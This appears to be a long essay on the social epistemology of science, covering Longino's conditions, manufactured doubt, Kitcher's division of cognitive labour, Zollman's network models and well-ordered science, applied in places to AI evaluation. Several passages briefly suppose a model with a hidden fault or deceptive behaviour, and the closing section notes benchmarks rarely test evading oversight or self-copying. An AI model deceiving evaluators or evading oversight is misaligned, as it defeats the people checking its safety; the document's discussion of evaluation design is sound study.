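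Communities with different standards may therefore reach different but equally acceptable accounts of the same process. Longino's example is the development of an organism. Researchers who study the effect of genes hold the environment constant, which prevents them from learning about the environment's effect, and their work may never combine with research on the environment into one theory. In *The Third Way*, a review of Longino's second book, Kitcher (2002) found this pluralism "unclear and unmotivated". It is easier to accept in biology than in a decision about whether to release a product, which requires a single answer.

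#### Standards that people apply unfairly

People can agree on a standard and still apply it unevenly. Lee and Schunn cite an experiment in which Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took articles that prestigious psychology journals had published and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names from obscure institutions. The journals rejected nearly 90 per cent of them, often for "serious methodological flaws". The reviewers were appealing to a good public standard and presumably believed they were applying it.

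The experiment is weaker evidence of prejudice than it first appears. These journals rejected about 80 per cent of all submissions, so if acceptance were largely a matter of luck, we would expect roughly this result whatever name was on the paper. But prejudice and inconsistency are both awkward for Longino, because reviewers who shared a standard still reached different verdicts on the same work.

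Lee and Schunn's own data come from 423 reviews of papers submitted to a cognitive science conference, which two people coded without knowing which discipline each review came from. Philosophers and psychologists didn't differ significantly in how much they praised or criticised. But 13 per cent of the philosophy reviews contained an inflammatory negative comment, against 7 per cent of the psychology reviews, and the conference rejected about 41 per cent of the philosophy papers and 20 per cent of the psychology papers. The philosophy papers may have been worse, so the rejection rates prove little, but the difference in tone suggests that reviewers bring their discipline's habits to a shared standard.

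Lee and Schunn extend Longino's theory to reviewers' judgments of papers. "This paper has weak methods" is a hypothesis, and the paper underdetermines it just as data underdetermine other hypotheses. The reviewer fills the gap with background assumptions, including assumptions about who does good work and how to talk about bad work. To expose these assumptions, a community needs critics who disagree about its own culture, and reviewers with rival theories of the subject may not disagree about that. A community can also test for the assumptions directly by sending reviewers the same work under different names.

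#### Outsiders who don't know the rules

Anna Leuschner, a philosopher sympathetic to Longino, argues that the condition is circular. An objective community has to include all relevant perspectives, but it needs objective standards to decide which perspectives are relevant, and it can only get those standards from an objective community. In practice, the existing members will use their own standards to keep out the people most likely to question them. Leuschner would instead settle membership by political decision, case by case, with measures such as hiring quotas. She offers the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a successful example.

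Eigi (2019), in *How to think about shared norms and pluralism without circularity*, accepts that there is a problem but doubts that a political decision is enough. Even if officials invite laypeople to join a scientific discussion, the experts can ignore them or steer them towards a predetermined conclusion. Researchers have documented this danger in planning for climate change. Eigi borrows a different idea of shared norms from the philosopher Isabelle Peschard. On this view, members of a community have to be accountable to one another, so that each can question the others and must respond when asked for reasons. They don't have to hold the same beliefs or follow the same methods.

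Eigi's example is the Arctic Climate Impact Assessment of 2005. Indigenous peoples of the Arctic knew things that the scientists did not, such as how predictable the weather used to be and how the snow and ice had changed. They also helped write and review parts of the report, and could choose how involved to be in each chapter. They didn't need scientific training to take part, but the project could hardly have worked unless each side thought the other worth answering.

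This mostly breaks the circle. A community can start with whatever standards it has, admit some people who don't share them all, and improve the standards in response to their criticism. But somebody still has to decide which outsiders are worth answering. That was easy for local people with decades of experience of sea ice, but mutual accountability doesn't settle the question.

### Tempered equality

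Longino has reworded her condition about authority more than once. In 1990 she asked for equality among qualified practitioners. In 1996 she wrote that a consensus must result from a dialogue in which "all relevant perspectives are represented", not from political or economic power or the exclusion of dissenters. She added that this doesn't give everyone equal authority on every matter, whatever their training or record. By 2002 she was calling the condition "tempered equality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any perspective is initially presumed able to contribute, but it can lose its equal standing if its holders don't engage with or respond to criticism.

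Where a community lacks this equality, the assumptions of powerful people survive because nobody who could challenge them is heard. In the extreme case of Soviet biology, Trofim Lysenko had Stalin's support and geneticists lost their jobs or worse, so the resulting agreement among biologists was worthless as evidence. Milder cases depend on who has lost their standing and why. A community is tempering equality as Longino intends if it stops replying to critics who have repeatedly ignored the answers to their objections, but it is failing the condition if it stops because of their employer, sex or nationality, or because a sponsor objected.

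Equality also brings in heterogeneity, which neither Longino's other conditions nor Merton's norms guarantee. Rolin (2021) notes that Longino separately claims that criticism needs a diversity of perspectives. The differences also have to be relevant. The philosopher Kristen Intemann, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Science*, wants people from "relevantly diverse social positions", whose experiences would lead them to examine background assumptions more rigorously. Adding a second man-the-hunter theorist from another continent to the debate over the chipped stones probably wouldn't have raised a new question.

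### Manufactured doubt

A scientific community that is open to criticism also lets in people who have no interest in finding the truth. From the 1950s, American cigarette companies paid for research and publicity that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. A 1969 internal memo at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson included the line "Doubt is our product." The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway later traced how some scientists who had helped the tobacco industry went on to dispute the evidence on global warming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that climate research was vulnerable to such efforts because it is complex and draws on many disciplines.

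Doubters can use Longino's conditions to support such campaigns by demanding a venue, complaining that nobody has changed their mind, appealing to the standard that scientists should consider all the evidence, and insisting on equality. Longino would have to reply that people who keep repeating an objection after others have answered it lose their equal standing. That is a good rule, but it takes effect slowly because answering an objection properly takes far longer than raising one, and a company that only wants to delay regulation gains from every year the argument lasts. The campaigns were also aimed at the public, who can't easily tell whether scientists have already settled a dispute.

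Biddle and Leuschner proposed in 2015 a way to tell harmful dissent from the useful kind. They distinguish the risk to producers, that people will wrongly think a safe product harmful, from the risk to the public, that people will wrongly think a harmful product safe. Dissent from a hypothesis does harm, on their account, when four things are all true:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
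- The dissenting research breaks established standards.
- It avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

The tobacco campaign meets the proposal's criteria. Wrongly rejecting the link led to a great many deaths, and the industry's research fell short of ordinary standards. To avoid unfair damage to cigarette sales, the industry accepted more risk to smokers, who would be the ones harmed if it was wrong. The proposal is attractive partly because it doesn't require proof of bad faith, which usually comes to light only when a court forces a company to open its files.

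Good critics break established standards too, and Longino's account depends on them. A complacent field might call every one of them a manufacturer of doubt. The other three requirements give some protection here. The women who challenged man the hunter were not protecting a producer at the public's expense, whatever anthropologists thought of their methods. The test is still one-sided, since equally shoddy research that exaggerated a danger to the public would pass it. That may be reasonable when the harm is irreversible, but it reflects a choice about which mistakes are worse, so the test isn't a neutral definition of bad science.

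Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Intemann doubt that any such criteria can reliably separate the two kinds of dissent, and fear that attempts to apply them will discourage legitimate critics. They would rather address the reasons the public distrusts scientists. Philosophers also disagree about those reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kitcher attributes doubt about climate change to a lack of good information amid widespread misinformation, whereas Elizabeth Anderson holds that ordinary people can check who is reliable but don't want to give up familiar ways of life.

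The criteria seem too contestable to use for deciding who may speak, but much better suited to deciding how much effort to put into a reply. A community can leave an objection on the record, link it to an earlier answer, and decline to reopen the discussion until the critic brings something new. This would prevent most of the delay an insincere critic could cause, with very little burden on sincere ones.

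### Harding and the view from the margins

Longino wants every relevant perspective to get a hearing, but the philosopher Sandra Harding thinks that some deserve more than a hearing. In *The science question in feminism* (1986), she objects to the view that male bias is simply bad science, which researchers could correct by following the existing rules more strictly. She argues that those rules had failed to detect the bias. The women's movement detected it, so Harding concludes that the politics of movements for emancipation can increase the objectivity of science, though scientists usually suppose that politics can only damage it.

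This leads to standpoint theory, which holds that a powerful group's beliefs tend to reflect its interests, so the people it excludes are better placed to see what it overlooks. Harding later called the resulting ideal "strong objectivity". Researchers should start from the lives of marginalised people and examine their own social position as critically as they do their subject matter. By this standard, research is only weakly objective if researchers keep values out of their methods but never ask who chose the questions.

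Harding's advice to go and find the people at the margins, instead of waiting for them to arrive, addresses something Longino's conditions miss. An open forum helps those who know about it and have time to attend, which may exclude the people with the most reason to object. People who suffer from an arrangement also have to understand it to get by, unlike those who benefit from it.

It is harder to say why their claims should then carry more weight. The main difficulty, which Harding herself raises, is that there is no single margin. Black women, working-class women and lesbians may each see things that other women do not, and they may disagree. Giving priority to the marginal standpoint doesn't settle whose account to prefer when they do. People who have suffered from an arrangement can also be mistaken about what causes it. Longino's view is safer here, because she would test their claims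 in the same way as anyone else's. But a community that took Harding's advice about where to look would have more claims to test, including some that its members would never have thought of.

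## Dividing research between methods and sharing the results

A community with more claims than people to test them has to decide who works on what. If everyone chooses the most promising approach, the community may do badly even if each choice is sensible.

In the 1770s almost every chemist in Europe accepted the phlogiston theory, which held that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 they had abandoned it for Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist had followed the evidence exactly, they would all have worked on phlogiston until noon and on Lavoisier's chemistry afterwards. Anyone in charge of European chemistry would have wanted people working on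 both while the evidence was that close.

Kitcher also gives a real example. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway. Du Toit was perhaps unreasonable to persist, but geology benefited because he did.

Du Toit could have pursued the theory without believing it. That makes the conflict milder, since nobody has to believe anything against the evidence, but it doesn't seem to remove it. Kitcher seems right to answer that people who care only about their own true beliefs have no reason to pursue a theory that is probably false, and that pursuing it makes sense only when they consider what everyone else is doing.

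### Ten evaluators and two methods

Suppose ten evaluators are looking for a hidden fault in an AI model, either by holding test conversations with it or by inspecting its internal workings. If n people use conversation tests, their chance of finding the fault is 0.6(1 − 0.5^n). If n people use inspection, it is 0.4(1 − 0.5^n). Each extra person halves the remaining distance to the method's ceiling, which is 0.6 for conversation tests and 0.4 for inspection. The two methods succeed or fail independently.

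If all ten people work on conversation tests, the chance of finding the fault is about 60 per cent, and the tenth person adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. If five people work on each method, conversation tests find the fault 58 per cent of the time and inspection finds it 39 per cent of the time. Both fail about 26 per cent of the time (0.419 × 0.6125), so the chance of finding the fault is about 74 per cent.

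| Conversation / inspection | Chance that somebody finds the fault | Chance of a prize for each person on conversation | Chance of a prize for each person on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 60% | 6.0% | – |
| 9 / 1 | 68% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 / 2 | 72% | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| 7 / 3 | 74% | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| 6 / 4 | 74% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| 5 / 5 | 74% | 11.6% | 7.8% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first two people who switch methods, and the exact split after that hardly matters.

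The benefit depends heavily on independence, so the methods have to miss different faults, not just look different. If inspection found only faults that conversation tests also found, the even split would succeed 58 per cent of the time, slightly less than leaving everyone where they were. If the two methods never succeeded on the same fault, which Kitcher assumes to keep the algebra simple, the split would succeed 97 per cent of the time.

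Kitcher works out when a community should divide between two methods. If the methods have ceilings p₁ and p₂ and returns diminish as they do here, it should divide when ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN, where N is the number of workers and k measures how quickly a method responds to extra people. In the example, the difference is about 0.4 and kN is about 6.9, so the condition is easily met. Sending everyone to one method makes sense only if there are very few people, the methods respond slowly to extra people, or the other method is far worse.

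Like Kitcher's model, the example assumes that everyone can recognise a real fault once somebody finds it. Combining verdicts is harder when evaluators raise false alarms or disagree.

### Why people crowd together, and how ambition might spread them

An evaluator who has seen these figures may still choose conversation tests, because someone working alone has a 30 per cent chance of finding the fault that way and a 20 per cent chance by inspection. Considering what colleagues are doing can make matters worse. If nine colleagues are already using conversation tests, an evaluator who wants to be using the method that succeeds can join them for a 60 per cent chance or inspect alone for a 20 per cent chance. In Kitcher's fable, a community of high-minded chemists reasons like this about the structure of an important molecule. They all choose the more promising method, it fails, and they still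 haven't found the structure.

Another community, made up of ruthless egoists, does better. Its chemists want a prize, and each one's chance of winning falls as more people use the same method. In the example of the ten evaluators, suppose that a method earns one prize if it finds the fault, and that each of its users is equally likely to receive it. If all ten use conversation tests, each has a 6 per cent chance of winning. The first to move to inspection would have a 20 per cent chance. Others follow until six are on conversation tests and four on inspection, when nobody gains by moving again. Kitcher's formula for the balance, p₁N/(p₁ + p₂), gives the same split, which in this example is also the best one for the community.

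Under the priority rule in science, most of the credit is supposed to go to whoever is first. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) explains the rule as a way of allocating resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. The rule also works tolerably well in the example. If the evaluators compete for a single prize, and a coin toss decides which method was first when both succeed, they settle at seven and three, and the community loses less than one percentage point.

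But the desire to be first also makes people hurry. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2019), in *Competition for priority and the cultural evolution of research strategies*, simulated scientists who could collect larger samples only by taking longer and risking that a rival would publish first. Competition pushed the population towards smaller samples and less reliable results. This is only a simulation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports sloppy and premature work in real "hot areas" such as stem cells and gene modification. Prizes might therefore lead evaluators to choose different methods but use them less well.

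The incentive to spread out may also be weaker than these models suggest. Stein (2021) compared the winners and losers of real priority races and found that the races are not winner-take-all. Teams that lost were 2.5 per cent less likely to publish and received 20 per cent fewer citations. If coming second does so little harm, scientists have less reason to avoid a crowded method.

Ambition fails to divide researchers between methods when a method needs several people to work well. Suppose either method reaches its ceiling with five people. Kitcher's formula for methods that need a critical mass then gives one person only a tenth of that ceiling and two people about a third. An evaluator who leaves the group of ten for inspection has a 4 per cent chance of a prize instead of 6, so nobody leaves. Two who leave together have a 7 per cent chance each, and others can then improve their chances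 by following. Kitcher concludes that a certain amount of autocracy can help science, because a laboratory director can move a whole group at once.

A company or regulator that hires ten evaluators is better placed than any laboratory director to divide work between methods, because it can tell four of them to use inspection. Kitcher calls a ruler with this power over science a "philosopher-monarch", but the monarch also knows exactly how promising each method is. No employer or scientist knows that. Kitcher defends the assumption of exact knowledge as an idealisation of the rough judgments scientists already make about which methods are overcrowded. Michael Weisberg's project, also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, instead models research as a landscape whose high points scientists discover only by exploring. An employer who has to learn this way should probably keep a few people on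 methods that look poor, since it can't otherwise find out whether they are.

### Solomon's well-distributed biases

The philosopher Miriam Solomon goes further than Kitcher. In *Social Empiricism* (2001), Solomon argues that many biases, including conservatism, competitiveness, deference to authority and a taste for elegant theories, can be useful if a community distributes them well. Rolin and Wray (2008) explain and criticise the theory in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy*. Solomon uses the neutral term "decision vector" for anything that influences the direction of research. Some decision vectors are empirical, such as being impressed by a theory's successful new predictions. The rest are non-empirical, such as the desire for fame, which may lead one scientist to adopt higher standards and another to commit fraud.

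Solomon thinks a community distributes its effort rationally when two conditions hold:

- Empirical decision vectors favour each theory in proportion to its empirical success.
- Non-empirical decision vectors favour equally all the theories that have some empirical success.

Individual scientists need only work on a theory that has some empirical success. They needn't be impartial or persuade one another. For example, one evaluator might distrust all of a model's self-reports, while another thinks measurements of its internal workings are meaningless. Both are biased, but together they would cover both methods.

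Longino makes deliberation the foundation of objectivity, while Solomon thinks it often produces groupthink and suppresses dissent. In *Group Deliberation, Social Cohesion, and Scientific Teamwork*, Deborah Tollefsen describes this as a disagreement between optimism and pessimism about deliberation. She takes neither side and looks at how small research teams work.

Solomon and Longino worry about partly different failures. Solomon's even distribution of researchers among theories keeps a community from losing a good theory because its members talked one another out of it. But researchers can only be distributed among theories already proposed. An even distribution of biases among the existing accounts of the chipped stones would not have produced the woman-the-gatherer account. Producing it took critics who questioned an assumption the existing accounts shared, and Longino's conditions are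 meant to encourage that kind of criticism.

Nothing ensures that biases will balance, either. Solomon denies that an invisible hand balances them, and gives the job to science policy makers and research funders. Rolin and Wray object that policy makers can't identify the relevant biases, some of which scientists don't recognise in themselves. They add that even if biases sometimes help, that doesn't mean individuals should be free to indulge them. A scientist whose reasons are challenged still has a duty to defend or revise them. These objections seem right for evaluators too. A regulator can easily find out which methods evaluators use, but has little hope of measuring their conservatism or vanity.

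Solomon also sets a demanding standard for ending disagreement, since she considers consensus appropriate only when one theory has all the empirical successes in its field. The historian Naomi Oreskes objects in *The devil is in the (historical) details* that arguably no theory has ever met this standard, not even plate tectonics, Solomon's own model case. A company that waited for such a consensus about an AI model's safety might never release the model.

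### How sharing results can mislead careful people

Shared results can mislead people even without the social pressure that the word "groupthink" suggests. Zollman (2007) shows this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* with an example of four medical researchers. Their estimates of the probability that a new treatment beats the old one are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses whichever treatment seems better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both get results that have a probability of 0.6 if it is worse and only 0.4 if it is better.

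If the researchers share these results, the four probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are below one half, so nobody uses the new treatment again. The old treatment is already well understood, and they learn nothing about the new one by using it, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own bad result, their probability would have fallen to about 0.56, and they would have kept using the new treatment, with a chance to correct the error. Two unlucky results like these occur together 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

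Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal had developed:

1. The old treatment works 50 per cent of the time, and everybody knows this. The new one works either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent of the time, and nobody knows which. In fact it is 50.1.
2. Each researcher starts with a random degree of confidence in the new treatment and gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment seems better.
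3. Researchers see their own results and those of the people they have links to, and revise their confidence by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
4. They repeat this until all of them have gone back to the old treatment, or all are more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better.

Zollman compared three ways of linking researchers. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one researcher is also linked to everyone else. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. Over 10,000 runs at each network size, researchers in the cycle found the better treatment most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. The complete network was the fastest, followed by the wheel and then the cycle. Among all possible networks of six researchers, success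 rates ranged from roughly 80 to 90 per cent, and the slowest networks took several times as many rounds as the fastest.

The cycle is more reliable because an unlucky batch of results reaches only a few people, and the rest go on collecting evidence. In networks of six, about four times as many people changed treatment after disappointing results in the complete network as in the most reliable one. If only one researcher was still using the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round.

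Nobody in this model pursues prizes or works on a treatment they think is worse, yet the division of labour still lasts long enough. Zollman regards this as an advantage over Kitcher's solution.

### Was it Palmer who stopped the search for ulcer bacteria?

Philosophers' favourite real example of this effect is the peptic ulcer. Since the nineteenth century, some doctors had suspected that bacteria cause ulcers, while others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that one of these, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of ulcers, and they later won a Nobel Prize. On the usual account, which Zollman adopted, everyone heard about Palmer's study and abandoned the bacterial hypothesis for thirty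 years.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether there was still any research on bacteria as a cause of ulcers for Palmer's study to stop. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before the study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed it in any detail, while 145 mentioned acid. Researchers had failed to replicate the early bacterial findings, and surgeons were having success with an operation that reduces stomach acid. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War.

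Papers in other languages might show otherwise, but this is good evidence that Palmer's influence has been exaggerated. Radomski and colleagues also question whether wide circulation was the problem, because the more people read a flawed study, the more likely one of them is to notice the flaw. In 1940, two researchers had pointed out that using the right stain was important, and Palmer cited their paper. Radomski and colleagues doubt that philosophers will easily find another historical case of harm from too much communication.

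The ulcer story is a better example for Kitcher. Whatever the reason researchers stopped working on bacteria, medicine would have gained a great deal if a few more of them had kept at it in the 1940s.

### How narrow the effect is

A treatment that works 50.1 per cent of the time is barely better than one that works 50 per cent of the time. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with larger differences, and the advantage of the cycle soon disappeared (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). The middle column below uses a standard calculation to show how many patients a trial would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

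| Success rate of the new treatment | Patients needed to tell it from 50% | Advantage of the cycle for ten researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | About 2 million | Present, as Zollman found |
| 51% | About 20,000 | Less than 2 percentage points |
| 52.5% or more | About 3,000 or fewer | None |

Ten researchers with 1,000 patients each can collect 10,000 results in one round, so at a success rate of 52.5 per cent they are very unlikely to be misled for long. Larger groups also benefit less from isolation. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle reached it 100 per cent of the time but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

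So isolation helps only where there are few researchers, small batches of data and options that are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model, but they cite other models in which it does. In those models, better-connected groups do better if researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse, or if some of them only want to persuade the others of their view. Zollman also has some experimental support. In one study, people searching for high payoffs seemed to do better in sparser networks when the search was difficult.

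Rosenstock and colleagues also argue, sensibly, that hiding data is an odd way to deal with a shortage of data. A community could instead have some members keep investigating both options, or require a minimum amount of evidence before anyone drops one. Either would let people use all the results without abandoning an option too soon.

### Working apart before comparing findings

Suppose five organisations are testing a model for deception, and the first to finish finds nothing. If the others hear this on their second day, some may turn to other dangers, and any deception the first one missed is then less likely to be found. AI evaluators often meet the conditions for Zollman's effect, because there are few of them and the behaviour they look for may be rare. So it is reasonable for them to keep their results to themselves until all have finished their planned tests. A contract requiring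 everyone to finish would provide much of the same benefit, though evaluators who know that a colleague found nothing may still look less hard.

Sharing plans is different from sharing results. If the five organisations don't tell one another which methods they intend to use, they may all choose the same one, for the reasons Kitcher gives. They should compare plans before they start, so that at least one of them uses the less popular method.

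Once the tests are over, the five organisations should pool all their results, including those that looked unimportant. Angere and Olsson (2016) note that groups who have divided up a question can't answer it until they share their findings. Pooling also helps when everyone has used the same method. Suppose a harmless model gives a suspicious answer in about one of every thousand conversations, and each organisation sees two in a thousand. Chance alone would produce two or more about a quarter of the time, so no organisation has strong evidence on its own. Together they have seen ten in five thousand, and chance alone would produce ten or more only about 3 per cent of the time.

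An evaluator whose method is improving should probably keep it for the next model, even when shared results make it tempting to switch to the method that found the most problems. In *Better than Best*, Jingyi Wu simulated groups working on a complicated problem. Groups whose members copied a solution better than their own did better than groups whose members always copied the best one available, because they explored more before settling.

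Separation can also do harm. Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor warn, in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, that arrangements that preserve diversity can delay agreement on a successful theory. For evaluators, the worst case is that one organisation has confirmed a serious fault and the others don't know about it. That organisation should report the fault immediately, even if the news influences everyone else's tests, because people may already be using the model.

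## Well-ordered science: who decides what gets tested

The evaluators who divided their work between conversation tests and inspection were all looking for the same hidden fault, which someone had already decided was worth looking for. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher asks who should make such decisions for science as a whole.

By 2001, Kitcher thought that no question is significant apart from what people need or wonder about. He had once taken for granted that some truths simply matter more than others and that scientists can tell which, so nobody would have to decide what gets tested. *Regarding scientific significance* (Magnus, 2008) goes through the alternatives to Kitcher's later view. We might call a truth significant if it leads to further truths, but a truth that only helps people catalogue trivia is itself trivial, so we would still have to say which further truths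 matter. Counting truths doesn't help either, because almost any line of inquiry could produce infinitely many.

A question can also lose its significance. Before the bacterium that causes syphilis was found, doctors studied how cases varied with climate and season, hoping for a clue to the cause. After the discovery hardly anyone cared about the answer, though it was still true. Some questions matter to people out of curiosity, as those about dinosaurs do, whether or not the answers are useful. But people differ in what they are curious about and which diseases threaten them, so the research agenda depends on whose interests count. Kitcher thinks these interests determine which questions scientists ask but don't affect which answers are true.

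### The ideal deliberation

Kitcher rejects two simple ways of choosing. In what he calls "vulgar democracy", research follows whatever citizens happen to want, however little they know about it. Under elitism, scientists or the people who pay them decide. His alternative is well-ordered science, in which research priorities match what informed, representative deliberators would choose. He imagines the deliberation roughly like this:

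1. Representatives of every point of view say what they would like research to achieve.
2. Scientists explain what research could do, and the representatives learn what the others want and why.
3. They revise their preferences, treating other people's aspirations as no less legitimate than their own, and agree on a list of priorities.
4. Impartial experts estimate how likely various projects are to serve those priorities and admit where they are unsure or disagree. A disinterested arbitrator uses the estimates to draw up several possible research programmes.
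5. The representatives discuss the costs, benefits and moral limits of each programme and vote for one.
6. Once the results are in, they decide how people should apply and share them.

If the subject were AI evaluation, one representative might at first want tests of whether a model helps with weapons, and another might want tests of whether it treats job applicants unfairly. An expert might tell them that good tests exist for only one of these. The moral limits might rule out testing a manipulative model on people who had not consented.

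Nobody has to hold this meeting, because science is well-ordered as long as the actual decisions match the ones the ideal body would make. Kitcher thought imitating the meeting with a whole population would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because real people are imperfect deliberators and their discussions are expensive. Magnus notes that a benevolent central office might match the ideal decisions better than any vote.

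### Can anyone know what the deliberators would choose?

If nobody holds the discussion, it is hard to see how anyone could know its result. Kitcher replies that critics who say this confuse an ideal with the means of reaching it, and that reformers need some idea of what they are aiming for. For example, he thinks ideal deliberators would adopt a fair-share principle, under which the money for research on each disease is proportional to the suffering it causes, at least when the diseases are about equally tractable. Actual spending is far from proportional. According to Reiss and Kitcher (2009), *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, in 2001 the world spent about $6 on malaria research for every year of healthy life lost to malaria, and about $102 on diabetes research for every year lost to diabetes.

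In *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, Larroulet Philippi (2019) argues that nothing in Kitcher's account leads specifically to the fair-share principle. The deliberators might prefer to help the worst-off people first, or to put equal effort into every disease however hard it is to treat. The principle also doesn't determine how to divide spending between medicine and cosmology. A real citizens' panel wouldn't settle the matter, because Kitcher's deliberators represent everyone affected, including people not yet born, and are devoted to promoting one another's wishes. In *Science's Social Responsibility*, a review of Kitcher's 2001 book in Issues in Science and Technology, the philosopher Dale Jamieson suspects that Kitcher has confused the policies he favours with those the procedure would produce.

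Larroulet Philippi seems right that nobody can work out the whole agenda this way, but we may still be able to use the ideal to condemn the worst agendas. Differences in tractability might justify some of the gap between malaria and diabetes, but it is hard to imagine informed and fair-minded people choosing a sixteenfold difference because malaria patients are poor. But as the economist Amartya Sen has argued about justice, people can often recognise an improvement without having an ideal in mind, so imagining Kitcher's deliberators may not add much.

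Kitcher revised the account in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave up the hypothetical standard and endorsed deliberative polling, in which members of the public who disagree about a technical issue discuss the evidence with scientists. Larroulet Philippi disputes this for research agendas and has the better evidence, since Kitcher still says in the book that an actual conversation of the ideal kind is impossible. Kitcher supports real procedures for simpler matters, such as the rules for experiments on animals.

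Brown, in a review also called *Science in a Democratic Society*, notes that Kitcher seems content to let an elite decide if its decisions come close to the ideal result. The philosopher John Dewey, whom Kitcher claims to follow, would have wanted people to take part even if they then chose something else. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, goes further and finds no good reason to judge science by an imaginary deliberation, either in Kitcher's arguments or in the traditional ones for democracy. One traditional argument is that people have more reason to accept decisions they helped to make, which doesn't apply if their participation is imaginary. An AI company could claim that its tests are the ones an informed public would have chosen, and nobody could check this unless the company had asked some of the public.

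### Experts, private money and borders

Asking the public doesn't remove the influence of experts. Paul Roth objected in 2003 that whoever picks the experts can bias the result. A panel that hears only from specialists in biological weapons will probably want a lot of tests for biological weapons. Kitcher assumes that the experts are impartial and report their disagreements, but real organisers can't assume that. Letting people with opposed interests each nominate some of the experts would help, although somebody would still have to choose the nominators.

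Private funding is a bigger obstacle. Companies paid for about 55 per cent of the world's biomedical research in 2003, and they need to recover their costs. Reiss and Kitcher use an estimate of $800 million for developing one new drug. At that cost, a disease that affects ten million people is worth a company's attention only if sufferers can pay $80 each on average, and people with diseases confined to the very poor can probably pay less than $10 a year. Fernández Pinto (2015), in *Commercialization and the Limits of Well-Ordered Science*, concludes that Kitcher's ideal is a limited guide for commercial research because it takes too little account of how the organisation of science has changed. Reiss and Kitcher respond by proposing reforms that would bring biomedical research closer to fair shares. This is reasonable because an ideal can show that a market neglects something, although somebody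 still has to change the law or find the money to fix it.

National decisions about research also affect people in other countries, who have no vote. By 2011 Kitcher's ideal conversation included all of humanity, present and future, which is fairer but makes the outcome even harder to predict. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments make decisions about science, has pointed out that democracies make these decisions in quite different ways and end up with different policies. There may therefore be no single answer to what a democracy would choose.

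### What AI evaluators test for

Accurate tests can miss a harm that nobody chose to test for. Suppose a model has one serious fault, equally likely to be any of five kinds. Evaluators test for four of them, and each test catches 95 per cent of the faults it targets. They will find the fault 76 per cent of the time. Making all four tests perfect would raise this to only 80 per cent, while adding a test that catches half the faults of the fifth kind would raise it to 86 per cent.

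In Europe, part of the list comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that follow it enjoy a presumption that they comply with the corresponding parts of the EU's AI Act. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, the code makes the developers of the most capable models assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
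- loss of human control over AI
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The four listed risks are a minimum, because developers must also look for other serious risks themselves. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports that the negotiators disagreed about whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal weight to other kinds of harm. The final list hardly mentions fundamental rights.

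A list like this influences what other people measure. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a public website that draws on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and sorts 1,188 items under the same four risks. The site has no category for a benchmark that measures a fifth risk, even an excellent one.

But a regulator can name a risk that nobody has a good public test for. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the code. On average, 61.6 per cent of the relevant questions were about a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2 per cent were about unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research on its own. Companies and outside evaluators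 also run private tests, which may cover these abilities. The number of questions is also a poor measure of effort, since one question might take a second to answer and another might take weeks to set up.

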